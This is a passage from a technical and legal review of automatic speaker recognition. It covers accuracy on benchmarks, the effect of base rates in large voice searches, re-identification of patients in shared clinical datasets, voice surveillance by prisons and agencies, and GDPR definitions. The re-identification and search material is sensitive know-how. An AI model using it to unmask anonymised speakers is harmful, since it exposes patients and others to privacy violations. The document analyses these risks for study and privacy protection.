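Networks such as ECAPA-TDNN need recordings labelled by speaker, which are scarce compared with speech in general. Self-supervised models such as WavLM and w2v-BERT 2.0 first train on unlabelled speech, partly by predicting hidden stretches of it. Engineers then adapt them to recognise speakers, for example by feeding a weighted average of the layers' outputs into a small ECAPA-TDNN in place of the spectrum.

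Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, started instead with a model that has about 580 million adjustable numbers and had been trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages. They compressed the output of each layer, joined the results and pooled them with attention to produce an embedding of 256 numbers. They trained the system on labelled YouTube clips of celebrities and other people. Removing about 80% of the model raised the error rate from 0.14% to 0.18% before score corrections, so a recogniser of this kind does not have to be this large.

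### Results on VoxCeleb

Researchers made VoxCeleb by automatically cutting clips of celebrities from YouTube videos. Its original test list has 37,611 pairs of clips. The hard list has 550,894 pairs, and both clips in each pair come from speakers of the same gender and nationality. The table gives equal error rates from several studies. Because the studies used different training data, the table shows overall progress, not the effect of each design.

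| System | Original list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|
| i-vector with PLDA | 8.8% | not given |
| x-vector with PLDA | 3.23% | 5.87% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.87% | 2.12% |
| WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN | 0.38% | 0.99% |
| ReDimNet2 | 0.29% | 0.99% |
| ResNet293 | 0.17% | 0.68% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0, adapted by Li and colleagues | 0.12% | 0.55% |

ReDimNet2 and ResNet293 are convolutional networks without self-supervised training. ResNet293 and the best w2v-BERT system both trained on VoxBlink2, a YouTube collection of more than 100,000 speakers, so the extra data may explain much of their lead over ECAPA-TDNN.

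The best systems now make so few errors on the original list that it can't reliably separate them. An error rate of 0.12% is about 45 wrong pairs, and 0.17% is about 64. Labelling errors also matter at this level. Huh, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge*, reviewed a yearly contest that ran from 2019 to 2023 on a similar test of 208,008 pairs. They checked the 232 pairs that all the top systems of 2022 and 2023 got wrong. Sixteen of these were labelled as the same speaker, but 12 of those labels were wrong. In eight of those 12, the clips came from siblings whom the data listed as one person, so the systems had correctly separated them. The other 216 pairs did come from different people, always of the same gender.

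The systems in the contest also improved quickly. The best error rate on the 2019 test fell from 1.26% in the first year to 0.47% in the last. Huh and colleagues conclude that such systems easily beat human listeners at recognising unfamiliar voices.

A system with a low EER can still reject many genuine speakers at a strict threshold. In *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025), a standard network tested on the hard list rejected 13.38% of genuine pairs when its threshold accepted one impostor pair in 1,000, and 27.92% when it accepted one in 10,000.

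### Results on phone calls and video

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. The 2024 round was the latest as of January 2026, according to the speaker recognition conference Odyssey 2026 (2026). Its recordings were phone calls and video soundtracks of people speaking Tunisian Arabic, French and English, according to the evaluation plan (NIST, 2024). Systems enrolled each person from one or three segments, each with about 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech, and had to recognise them in another 5 to 60 seconds. Some comparisons crossed from one language to another or from a phone call to a video. None paired a man with a woman, which would have been easy to get right.

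Each of the eleven teams entered a system trained only on data that NIST had specified, and could enter another trained on any data. Villalba and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had an EER of 5.96% with the specified data and 3.60% with extra data. Both entries combined five systems. NIST does not name teams in its reports, so it is unclear how these figures ranked. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) confirm in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that unrestricted training data helped considerably. They also found that some systems did better with three 10-second enrolment segments than with three 60-second ones.

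NIST's main measure is a cost that treats false acceptances as a much bigger problem than the EER does:

cost = false rejection rate + β × false acceptance rate

β is 99 if one comparison in 100 is genuine, and 199 if one in 200 is. A system that rejects everybody has a cost of 1. With β at 99, a false acceptance rate of 1% adds 0.99 to the cost, so it is almost as bad as rejecting everybody. NIST averages the results for both values of β. Villalba and colleagues' better entry had a cost of 0.366, so on average it missed no more than 37% of genuine matches at the thresholds it had to use. This is a more sobering result than an EER of 3.60%, but more relevant to an investigator who expects most comparisons to involve strangers.

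Good results on VoxCeleb do not carry over fully to this test. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) tried one public network on both and found error rates of 0.76% on VoxCeleb and 8.06% on NIST's data. The second figure seems to come from a version adjusted to phone speech, so the unadjusted network might have done worse still. Phone calls in the NIST data are sampled 8,000 times a second, half the rate of most research recordings, so they contain no sound above 4,000 Hz.

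A large self-supervised model does not guarantee good results either. Barahona and colleagues adapted a multilingual model called XLS-R and had an error rate of 11.69%, worse than some of their systems that used far less data. Villalba and colleagues started from the same model and had an error rate of 4.42%, their best result from a single system. The two teams used different labelled data and scoring methods, so the comparison does not show which choice mattered most, but it does show that the base model alone is a poor guide to a recogniser's accuracy.

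### What raises errors

The rows in the table come from different systems and tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| What changes | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Length of VoxCeleb clips, mean of 18 systems | 3 seconds: 4.7% | half a second: 31.2% |
| People talking over each other in meetings, mean of 18 systems | light: 4.8% | heavy: 17.6% |
| Noise, filtering and compression, ReDimNet2 on 4-second clips | original clips: 1.60% | 26 distorted versions: 7.21% |
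| Acting, 2020 contest winner | 2019 test: 0.80% | 2020 test, which adds film scenes: 3.58% |
| Age of the speaker, 2022 contest winner | ordinary pairs: 0.90% | large age gaps: 1.33% |
| Background sound, 2022 contest winner | ordinary pairs: 0.90% | different people in the same video: 1.35% |
| Phone or video, Villalba and colleagues | same source: 2.98% | different sources: 3.77% |
| Language, Villalba and colleagues | same language: 3.16% | different languages: 3.59% |

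Short clips are hard to compare because they contain few sounds, and the two clips may share hardly any. Longer clips reduce errors even for the best systems. When both clips were longer than eight seconds, one of the 2023 contest winners had an error rate of 0.03%, or five wrong decisions in 16,576 pairs.

Most pairs of different people in VoxCeleb come from different videos, so a system can tell them apart by the sound of the room or the microphone, as the background row shows. Huh and colleagues removed this clue by pairing different people from the same video. When they combined such pairs with large age gaps, the winner's error rate reached 2.07%. A simpler baseline system's error rate rose from 1.47% to 9.27%, so better training had removed much of the weakness but not all.

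Engineers can reduce errors from distortion by training on distorted speech. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) retrained ReDimNet2 on 63,934 speakers, using simulated phone lines, audio compression, noise and room echo. The error rate on distorted clips fell from 7.21% to 1.99%. They made the test clips with the same kinds of simulation, so the gain on real phone calls could be smaller.

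A change of language can matter far more than the NIST figures suggest. Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed (2025), in *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing*, tested a ready-made network on UNESCO radio recordings from the 1950s to the early 1980s. The mean cosine similarity between two recordings of the same person was 0.71 when the language was the same and 0.53 when it differed. The cross-language scores were also more widely spread. Their median was 0.60, so a system with its threshold there would have rejected about half of these genuine matches.

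These figures depend on old catalogue entries, some of which may name the wrong person. Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed suspect this because a small cluster of same-language pairs scored very low. Such mistakes would lower the 0.71, so the true effect of language could be larger, unless similar mistakes also affected the different-language pairs. Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed did not report scores for different people, so the study cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Villalba and colleagues had also adjusted their system to the languages in the test, whereas the archive study used its network without adjustment, which may explain part of the difference.

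In the same archive, similarity between one person's recordings fell as the gap between them grew, then levelled off after about ten years. Few pairs were more than 15 years apart. Ageing voices may not be the only cause of the fall, because older recordings may also differ in equipment.

### How systems perform in unfamiliar conditions

*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems on 9.15 million pairs, grouped into 11 kinds of condition. The best system, an adapted w2v-BERT 2.0, had an average equal error rate (EER) of 9.96%. Li and colleagues had reported an EER of 0.14% on VoxCeleb for a system of this kind.

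Two conditions were especially hard. The strongest systems had error rates of 26% to 27% when comparing recordings from different genres of Chinese media, in a collection that includes singing, drama and advertisements, and 20% to 22% when dealing with accents and dialects. At these rates, a match is nearly useless as proof of identity without other evidence.

Differences between training and test data explain some of the gap. Fourteen of the systems had trained on VoxCeleb, and for ordinary media speech their average error rate was 2.24% on VoxCeleb's own tests but 16.09% on Chinese recordings. Training on recordings similar to those in the test can reduce errors a great deal. Li and colleagues trained their system on the Chinese collection, and its error rate on that collection's standard test was 4.67%.

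The benchmark may somewhat overstate the error rates of a carefully deployed system, because Shangguan and colleagues used plain cosine scores without further training or correction. Its categories also overlap, since a recording in another dialect may come from another microphone too. But an organisation that uses a public model unchanged is using it much as Shangguan and colleagues did, and should test it on its own callers before relying on published error rates.

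### Differences between groups of people

The best systems are almost equally accurate for men and women, and which group they recognise better depends on the measure. In the 2023 VoxCeleb contest, one winning system had an error rate of 0.43% for men and 0.59% for women. Huh and colleagues attribute this gap to the training data, in which 61% of the speakers are men.

In the NIST evaluation, Villalba and colleagues found that men and women had the same equal error rate (EER), 5.60%, with the specified training data, but the detection cost was 0.588 for men and 0.495 for women. The EER is calculated at a threshold chosen separately for each group, whereas the detection cost depends on the thresholds the system actually applies, which suited men's scores less well. A company that checks only the EER for each group could therefore miss a difference that its customers experience.

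Error rates also differ by language and accent. Huh and colleagues compared five languages in the 2021 contest and found considerable variation. None of the systems did best on English, although it was the most common language in the training data. The German result rested on only 1,066 pairs and the English one on 282,039, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Shangguan and colleagues' benchmark has high error rates for accents, but these are averages over many speakers and don't show which accents fare worst. Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed cite a 2022 study by Hutiri and Ding that found biases by age, gender, language and nationality.

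Error rates also depend on how similar the impostors are to the target speaker. In Borodin and colleagues' tests, error rates were about twice as high on VoxCeleb's hard list, which matches speakers by gender and nationality, as on a list that does not. A system that rarely confuses random strangers may more often confuse two women from the same country, and a search through many people will usually include some who resemble the target.

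### What general speech models can do

A speech model can hold information about who is speaking even if nobody designed it to recognise people. Li and colleagues left w2v-BERT 2.0 unchanged and trained only added layers, about 1% of its size, on speech labelled by speaker. The combined system had an error rate of 0.43% on VoxCeleb's original test list, half that of ECAPA-TDNN. The added layers could not have achieved this unless the model's internal values already separated voices well. But the unchanged model does not output a voiceprint or compare speakers, so somebody has to build a recogniser that uses those values.

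Conversational AI models that accept speech raise a more direct concern, because a user can ask them who is talking. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI treated speaker identification as a risk and said it had trained the model to refuse such requests. Refusals limit what ordinary users can obtain, but they do not show how well the model could recognise a voice. To measure that, testers would need its answers or scores for many pairs of recordings, as they do for any other recogniser.

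## Finding one voice among many

Equal error rates describe comparisons between two recordings. A search repeats that comparison for every person on a list, and every comparison with a stranger is another chance of a false match. Suppose an investigator has a recording of an unknown caller and a database of a million people who did not make the call. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false matches is:

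1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

If the caller is also in the database and the system matches him, the investigator has about 1,001 names, of which one is right. Any given match therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of being the caller, even though the system correctly rejects 99.9% of strangers. The base rate, which is the share of comparisons between recordings of the same person, is about one in a million here.

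Much shorter lists cause trouble too. If p is the false acceptance rate and N is the number of strangers on the list, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 6% for 60 strangers, 45% for 600 and 99.8% for 6,000. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true, because some voices resemble many others.

### Stricter thresholds, shorter lists and more speech

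Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses genuine ones. The network tested in *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* missed 13% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, and 28% at 0.01%. At those rates, a search for one speaker among a million others would return about 1,000 wrong names with an 87% chance of including the right one, or about 100 wrong names with a 72% chance. Even on the shorter list, more than 99% of the names would be wrong.

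A short list of suspects helps far more. Suppose other evidence shows that one of ten people made the call. At the looser threshold, the nine innocent people produce 0.009 false matches on average, so the probability that a match is right is about 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.009), or 99%. Only the number of innocent people differs from the search through a million. The probability would be lower if the police had picked the ten because they sounded like the caller.

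More speech also helps, up to a point. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *VoxBlink2*, searched lists of YouTube speakers with a network whose equal error rate on VoxCeleb was 1.02%. Half the speakers they searched for were on the list. The table shows how often the system correctly identified a listed speaker. A false alarm is a search for an unlisted speaker that returns a name.

| People on the list | 1% false alarms, one clip per person | 1% false alarms, five clips | 0.1% false alarms, one clip | 0.1% false alarms, five clips |
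|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93% | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| 600 | 83% | 95% | 69% | 92% |
| 6,000 | 66% | 87% | 21% | 25% |

The false alarm rate here applies to a whole search, which is much stricter than applying the same rate to a single comparison. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of searches with 6,000 people on the list, the system can wrongly accept only about one in six million comparisons between different people.

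Extra clips made up for much of the effect of a longer list, except in the last row at the strictest setting. Labelling errors may explain part of the collapse there. Lin and colleagues took the test speakers from a cleaned version of an earlier, automatically gathered collection whose accuracy they put at 72%. If a few "unlisted" speakers were on the list under another account, the system would have matched them with high scores, and the threshold would have had to be set above those scores.

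### Why longer lists cause more false alarms

Banks keep watchlists of known fraudsters' voices and compare incoming callers with them. In *VoxWatch*, Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) simulated this with celebrities' voices, using 30 seconds of speech to enrol each person on the list and 5 seconds from each caller. They set the threshold so that the system missed 5% of the people on the list. For their weakest network, the share of other callers wrongly flagged rose from 2.4% with 50 people on the list to 16.1% with 500.

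The system compares each caller with everyone on the list and keeps only the highest score. A longer list gives an innocent caller more chances of resembling somebody, so the caller's highest score tends to rise, while a listed person's score against their own voiceprint stays the same. Making the list ten times as long raised false alarms from 2.4% to 16.1%, less than the about 22% expected if the comparisons had been independent. This suggests that the errors repeatedly involved the same callers, probably people whose voices resemble many others.

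When the system correctly detected that a caller was on the list, it named the right person more than 99% of the time. Detecting whether a caller was on the list was harder. Accuracy claims based on tests like Kersta's, in which the right answer is always present, don't account for this harder task.

Peri and colleagues also found that recordings longer than about 30 seconds brought little further benefit. Better networks helped more than longer recordings. The strongest single network had a false alarm rate of 3.7% with 1,210 people on the list, or 2.9% after a correction for recording quality. Combining two networks cut false alarms by 44% compared with the better of the two, but the rate still rose as the list grew.

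Other biometrics behave similarly. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that the chance of ranking the right person first falls linearly with the logarithm of the list's length, while the equal error rate stays about the same. A company could therefore test its system on larger and larger databases and see little change in the equal error rate, even as its searches got worse. The research on faces reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) shows the same mechanism: a larger database is more likely to contain a strong lookalike.

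Current systems still struggle with fairly short lists of possible speakers when the recordings are difficult. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ReDimNet2 to label who was speaking in meetings. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it correctly named the speaker of 88% of segments in artificial meetings that the researchers had assembled from audiobooks, with 150 people on the list. In real Korean meetings, the figure was 82%, with only 53 people on the list. Many segments were short, and some contained mistakes made when the audio was first split by speaker.

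They raised these figures to 91% and 85% by also using each segment's scores against the other voices on the list. If Anna's voice usually scores fairly high against Beth's and low against Carla's, a segment that comes from Anna should show the same pattern. An impostor may score high against Anna but will probably score differently against everyone else.

When Heo and colleagues used the list in an older way, rescaling each person's scores by their average similarity to the others on it, accuracy in the real meetings fell from 82% to as little as 42%. Several people had enrolled from the same meeting, so their voiceprints shared the sound of its room and microphone. The rescaling lowered their scores as if their voices were alike. The system then missed many of their segments and wrongly matched many others to people who had enrolled separately. Someone's risk of a false match can therefore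 depend on how they were enrolled as well as how they sound.

### Matching patients' recordings to named voices

A search can also compare many unknown voices with many known ones. Researchers who share recordings of patients' speech usually remove the names first. Wiepert and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify the patients from their voices alone. In their scenario, the attacker collects recordings of named people, perhaps from YouTube, and compares each one with every unknown speaker in the shared dataset. The number of comparisons, or search space, is the number of known speakers multiplied by the number of unknown speakers.

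The attacker's system computed embeddings with ECAPA-TDNN and scored them with PLDA. For the main experiments, the researchers drew both known and unknown speakers from VoxCeleb, which has more than 7,000 speakers. Only five people belonged to both groups, since most patients would have no named recording that an attacker was likely to find. The researchers used all available recordings of each known speaker but only one of each unknown speaker, which they kept out of the known set. They compared 163 unknown speakers with 1,000 to 7,205 known ones, then 150 to 1,000 unknown speakers with 6,000 known ones. For each size they reported, they ran the experiment with 50 random selections of people.

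They also assumed that the attacker would rather miss people than name the wrong ones. The threshold minimised this cost:

cost = 0.1 × 0.001 × false rejections + 10 × 0.999 × false acceptances

The formula gives a false acceptance about 100,000 times the weight of a false rejection. At the resulting strict threshold, the system found only about two of the five people it could have found, regardless of the search's size.

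| Comparisons | Average false matches | False matches per correct match | Share of matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 3 million | about 2 | about 1 | about 50% |
| 6 million | 2.84 | 1.41 | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. With 1.41 false matches for every correct one, 1 / 2.41, or 41%, of matches are correct. The false acceptance rate stayed low throughout, at roughly one false match per 2.5 million comparisons. Matches became less reliable because the number of comparisons grew while the number of people to be found did not.

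Two further experiments gave the attacker an advantage. In one, the attacker knew that exactly five of the unknown speakers were also in the known set, and kept only the five best matches. This barely helped at 6 million comparisons, which still produced 1.24 false matches per correct one, because some strangers scored higher than genuine matches. In the other, every unknown speaker was also in the known set, and 6 million comparisons produced only 0.008 false matches per correct one, so more than 99% of the matches were right.

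### How the type of speech changes the result

The second dataset held recordings of 941 people who took speech tests at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Most had a speech disorder. Wiepert and colleagues compared 500 known speakers with 55 unknown ones, again with five people appearing in both groups, over 20 random selections. When both groups repeated sentences, the system made 0.54 false matches for every correct match. The table gives this ratio for the other tasks.

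| Task the unknown speakers performed | Known speakers repeated sentences | Known speakers did the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating single words | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| Repeating "puh-tuh-kuh" quickly | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Reading a passage aloud | 1.09 | not given |
| Repeating one syllable, such as "puh", quickly | 8 | 1.17 |
| Holding the vowel "aaah" | 98.5 | 0.39 |

A held vowel was almost useless for finding someone whose known recordings were sentences. But when both recordings were held vowels, the system did better than it had with sentences. A plausible reason is that a steady "aaah" leaves little room for changes in wording, rhythm or emphasis, so more of the difference between two recordings comes from the speakers. If a hospital shares only vowel recordings, the speakers are therefore fairly safe from being identified unless someone publishes a collection of vowel recordings with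 names attached.

Combining all of an unknown speaker's speech tasks into one averaged embedding made the attack less effective, with 2.56 false matches for each correct one. The vowels and rapid syllables probably diluted the useful information from the sentences.

The clinical results look poor beside those from VoxCeleb, given that each search made only 27,500 comparisons. The researchers suggest several causes, including the speech disorders, having less data for fitting PLDA, and the unknown speakers all saying the same sentence. The threshold was also much looser, weighting a false acceptance 99 times as heavily as a false rejection instead of about 100,000 times. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing tasks, but not for comparing the patients with VoxCeleb's celebrities.

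### Is the practical risk small?

Wiepert and colleagues conclude that re-identification is possible in some circumstances but that the practical risk appears small when the search space is large. They recommend sharing larger datasets, because more unknown speakers mean more false matches.

That advice depends on how the experiment was set up. The number of people in both groups stayed at five while the unknown group grew from 150 to 1,000, so the share of patients with a named recording fell from about 3% to 0.5%. In a real dataset, adding patients would normally also add people with recordings online. If 3% of the 1,000 unknown speakers had been in the known set, the system would have correctly matched about 12 of them at the same success rate, with the same 2.84 false matches. About 81% of its matches would then have been right, instead of 41%. A larger dataset therefore gives each patient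 little extra protection unless the added patients are less likely than the existing ones to have named recordings online.

Even a match with a 41% chance of being right is a strong lead, because before the search a randomly chosen pair of known and unknown speakers had less than a one in a million chance of being the same person. An attacker who can check a few candidates by other means may not need the software to be right every time.

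The conclusion is weakest when an attacker is looking for one particular person. Suppose an employer suspects that Anna took part in a study and compares her voice with 1,000 shared recordings. At the false acceptance rate in the VoxCeleb experiments, the expected number of false matches is 0.0004, so any match would almost certainly be Anna. The system might well miss her at that threshold, but with so few comparisons the employer could lower it and still expect few false matches.

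The study's attacker was limited in other ways. With one recording per unknown speaker, the attacker could not combine several samples of the same voice, which usually helps when the samples are similar. The attacker also had no side information, such as age or diagnosis, which could narrow the search. ECAPA-TDNN dates from 2020, and the best current systems make far fewer errors on VoxCeleb, so a present-day attacker would probably do better.

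The study's main results may overstate the risk in one respect, because ECAPA-TDNN had already trained on most of the VoxCeleb recordings in the test and so separated those speakers better than it would separate strangers. Wiepert and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the true risk to lie between their main results and those of a smaller test on speakers the network had not heard. The study does not show whether newer software would more than make up for the loss of this advantage. Its finding about search space is sound, but its low estimate of risk applies to an attacker who tries to name a whole dataset, has a poor collection of known voices and knows nothing else about the patients.

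### Identity measured in bits

Bits measure how far a piece of evidence narrows a search. Each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits, the number of times N can be halved before one is left. That is about 20 bits for a city of a million people and about 33 for the world's 8 billion.

On VoxCeleb, the system accepted about 40% of pairs of recordings from the same person and one in 2.4 million pairs from different people. A match was therefore about 960,000 times as likely for the right person as for a stranger, a likelihood ratio whose logarithm is about 20 bits. In a city of a million people, all initially equally likely to be the speaker, a match would be right about half the time. Among 8 billion people, a match would fall 13 bits short of even odds, and the system would produce about 3,300 false matches. These estimates extrapolate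 from celebrities whose voices were mostly in the network's training data, so they probably overstate the system's accuracy.

A threshold also throws information away. A speaker who comes third out of 10,000 has not been identified, but the ranking has still made almost everyone else less likely. Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, proposed a measure that includes this information, called similarity rank disclosure. They compare a recording with reference samples from N speakers, sort the speakers by similarity and note where the true one falls. After many recordings, they know how often the true speaker lands at each rank. For rank k:

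disclosure = log₂(N × pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that the true speaker lands at rank k. Suppose there are 40 speakers and the true one ranks first 80% of the time. Then N × pₖ is 40 × 0.8, or 32, and the disclosure is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. The comparison has raised the first-ranked speaker's chance of being the right one from 1 in 40 to 32 in 40. If every rank were equally likely, pₖ would be 1/40 and the disclosure would be zero. The disclosure is negative at ranks where pₖ is below 1/40, because a speaker placed there is less likely to be the right one than before the comparison.

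*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula with a sign error, as −log₂ pₖ − log₂ N, which would give −5 bits in the example. The formula in the original paper has a different error and would give 5.6 bits, more than the 5.3 bits needed to identify one of 40 people. Both papers' results fit the version above. For unaltered speech, for instance, Chandra and colleagues found that the true speaker came first among 40 in 56.63% of cases and reported 4.50 bits, which is log₂(40 × 0.5663).

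Bäckström and colleagues applied the measure to pitch, speech sounds and word style from phone conversations between 11,696 people, and to speaker embeddings from clips of 1,251 celebrities in VoxCeleb. "Speech sounds" means how often a speaker produced each of 256 sound units that a neural network had learned. Word style includes features such as filler words and emotional vocabulary, but not the topic of conversation.

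| Information | Average disclosure | Highest disclosure at any rank | True speaker came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word style, 2 minutes | 0.66 bits | 6.10 bits | 0.58% |
| Pitch, 30 seconds | 0.99 bits | 5.48 bits | 0.38% |
| Speech sounds, 30 seconds | 2.45 bits | 10.30 bits | 10.77% |
| Speaker embedding, one clip | 9.97 bits | 10.24 bits | 96.74% |

Pitch alone hardly ever identified anyone, but on average it halved the list of candidates. Bits from independent sources add up, so word style, pitch and speech sounds could together supply up to 4.1 bits, enough to cut the list to about a seventeenth of its length. The real total is probably lower, since the three are unlikely to be fully independent.

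The size of the test group limits these results. Identifying one of the 1,251 people in VoxCeleb takes only 10.3 bits, so no method could have scored higher on it. The embedding's 9.97 bits came close to that limit, so they do not show how much identifying information a voice contains. The phone conversations had a limit of 13.5 bits, which is why speech sounds could reach a slightly higher maximum than embeddings. A larger group might reveal more, but not necessarily the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world.

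The number of bits measured for a voice also depends on the recordings and the software. Chandra and colleagues used the same type of network on audiobooks, and it ranked the true speaker first among 40 people less often than Bäckström and colleagues had found among 1,251. The two teams used different speech and differently trained versions of the network, and Bäckström and colleagues' version had been trained on VoxCeleb.

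Some people are also unusually easy to identify, which averages don't show. For every kind of information, including pitch, Bäckström and colleagues estimated that a few speakers disclosed nearly the maximum amount. More speech made people easier to identify by pitch at first, but the gain levelled off and slightly reversed, probably because a person's pitch drifts during a long recording.

### Voice searches by prisons, police and intelligence agencies

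US prisons run some of the best-documented large voice databases. The Intercept (2019) reported that they held voiceprints of at least 200,000 prisoners. New York had enrolled about 92% of its nearly 50,000 prisoners, and Texas required anyone who wanted to make calls to enrol. A contract in Alachua County, Florida, provided for a "covert voice print enrollment process". The Appeal found similar programmes in county jails in several states. These jails can keep the voiceprints of people whose charges are later dropped.

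Much of the software came from Securus, a prison phone company. The US Department of Defense had helped fund its development with a $50 million grant because it wanted to find terrorists' calls among millions of others. Prisons use the software partly to check whether a caller is the prisoner whose PIN he entered. This is verification, so the number of false alarms depends on the number of calls, not the length of the list. Securus's estimates for New York imply about 21 million calls a year. If the system checked them all and wrongly rejected 1%, it would flag about 210,000 ordinary calls.

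New York's system could also search other recorded calls for the voice of someone outside the prison. Officials said they did not attach names to these voiceprints, so the search was meant to show that the same person had spoken to several prisoners, without identifying that person. If each of 20 million stored calls counts as one comparison, a false acceptance rate of 0.1% would produce 20,000 false matches. The rate Wiepert and colleagues measured on celebrity interviews would produce about eight, but voices are usually harder to match on phone calls. Securus advertised "pinpoint voice accuracy", but an investigator could not tell from that which figure is closer.

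A newer product, Verus Voice AI, offers the same kind of search. LEO Technologies, a Texas company, launched it in July 2026 to identify speakers on prison calls. According to *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026), the company advertises on its website an instant search of every recorded conversation for any voice an agency uploads. The company says in its press release that qualified staff review every finding before anyone acts on it. This review could catch many errors if staff check the number dialled or what the speakers said. Comparing the two voices by ear would add much less, because the best systems already recognise strangers' voices better than people do.

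Police and intelligence agencies also use voice searches, though fewer details are public. The Intercept (2018) reported that the US National Security Agency had used speaker recognition since at least 2004 to monitor terrorists, politicians and its own employees, among others. It also reported that more than half of the 91 police departments in an Interpol survey ran automated speaker identification. Bliss reports in *Global Voice Recognition Database Alarms Privacy Groups* that Interpol took part in a four-year project to build a voice identification system, and that the project received more than 10 million euros from the EU.

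Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that the Chinese government was building a national database of voice samples and developing a pilot system with the company iFlytek to pick out targeted voices in phone conversations. According to Time, the database then held tens of thousands of samples.

In October 2026 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies for information about a system to identify the voices of detainees and the people they call, as Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the agency wants to build voice profiles from millions of calls it has already recorded, including the voices of people outside detention. When a potential contractor asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency said it had not yet specified a period.

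## When a recording becomes biometric data in European law

A voice recording is almost always personal data, so the GDPR applies to it well before anyone uses biometrics to search it for a particular voice. The GDPR defines biometric data as a narrower category of personal data and adds its strictest limits when someone uses biometric data to identify a person. Regulators disagree about when a voice recording becomes biometric data.

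### Why a recording is personal data even without a name

Under Article 4(1), personal data is any information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person. A recording of an identifiable speaker is therefore personal data even if nobody has yet worked out who is talking. Whether the speaker is identifiable depends on the means that the holder of the recording or somebody else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering factors such as cost, time and available technology.

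Anna's message to her bank meets this test in several ways. Her number appears in the call log, she may mention her mortgage, and an employee may know her voice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, warns in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) that both the content of a message and the voice itself can identify a speaker. Deleting Anna's name from the file therefore leaves other ways to identify her.

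Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, took a similar position in January 2026. According to its *AI voice transcription*, a voice is generally personal data, but how well it identifies someone depends on the circumstances. People who know the speaker or have another recording to compare can identify the speaker more easily.

The AEPD has been less careful in individual cases. In May 2025 it fined a media company 30,000 euros over an online news item about a violent crime. The company had pixelated the faces of the minors involved, who included victims and perpetrators, but left at least three of their voices unaltered. According to the legal site datenrecht.ch, the AEPD reasoned that a voice has unique and unmistakable characteristics and that AI tools can now identify people by it. It did not examine in detail how likely identification was. Its claim that voices are unique goes further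 than the evidence, but the AEPD did not need that claim to reach its decision, because classmates and neighbours could have recognised the children without software.

In an appeal against an earlier fine, the media company Conecta5 argued to the AEPD that it was debatable whether a voice as such is personal data, and that the victim's identification was not beyond doubt. The second argument is weak because the law does not require certainty. The first has some merit for very short clips without context. Recognition systems perform poorly on such clips, so a single "yes" from an unknown person, without a date or phone number, may not be enough to identify the speaker by realistic means.

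The AEPD adds that the GDPR would not apply to transcribing a synthetic voice, or one altered at the source so that it no longer identifies the speaker. The words and the call's metadata can still be personal data. A synthetic voice that copies Anna's is a harder case, because listeners may still connect it with her.

### The four parts of the definition

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that come from "specific technical processing" relating to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The article gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples but does not mention voices.

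The first part of the legal definition excludes some data that engineers would call biometric. It requires a link to a particular person, which the international standard for biometric vocabulary does not (Jasserand, 2016, *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*).

The GDPR does not explain "specific technical processing". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK version, which defines biometric data in the same way. The ICO's *Biometric recognition* applies the phrase to operations that make it possible to identify someone uniquely from their traits, such as extracting features from a recording and storing them as a template (the general term for a biometric reference such as a voiceprint). The ICO (2024) also gives the example of software that analyses a recording for tone, pitch, accent and inflection.

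The European Commission's original proposal had no such requirement. Jasserand records that its definition covered any data about a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics that allowed unique identification, which could have included a clear recording of a voice. Legislators added the requirement later, presumably to narrow the definition.

A voice easily meets the third part, since it depends on both the body and learned habits. Jasserand lists voice as a behavioural trait and the ICO lists it as a physical or physiological one, but the definition covers all three. A plain transcript of Anna's message, however, would not normally be biometric data, because the fact that she has a mortgage is information about her finances, not a characteristic of her body or behaviour.

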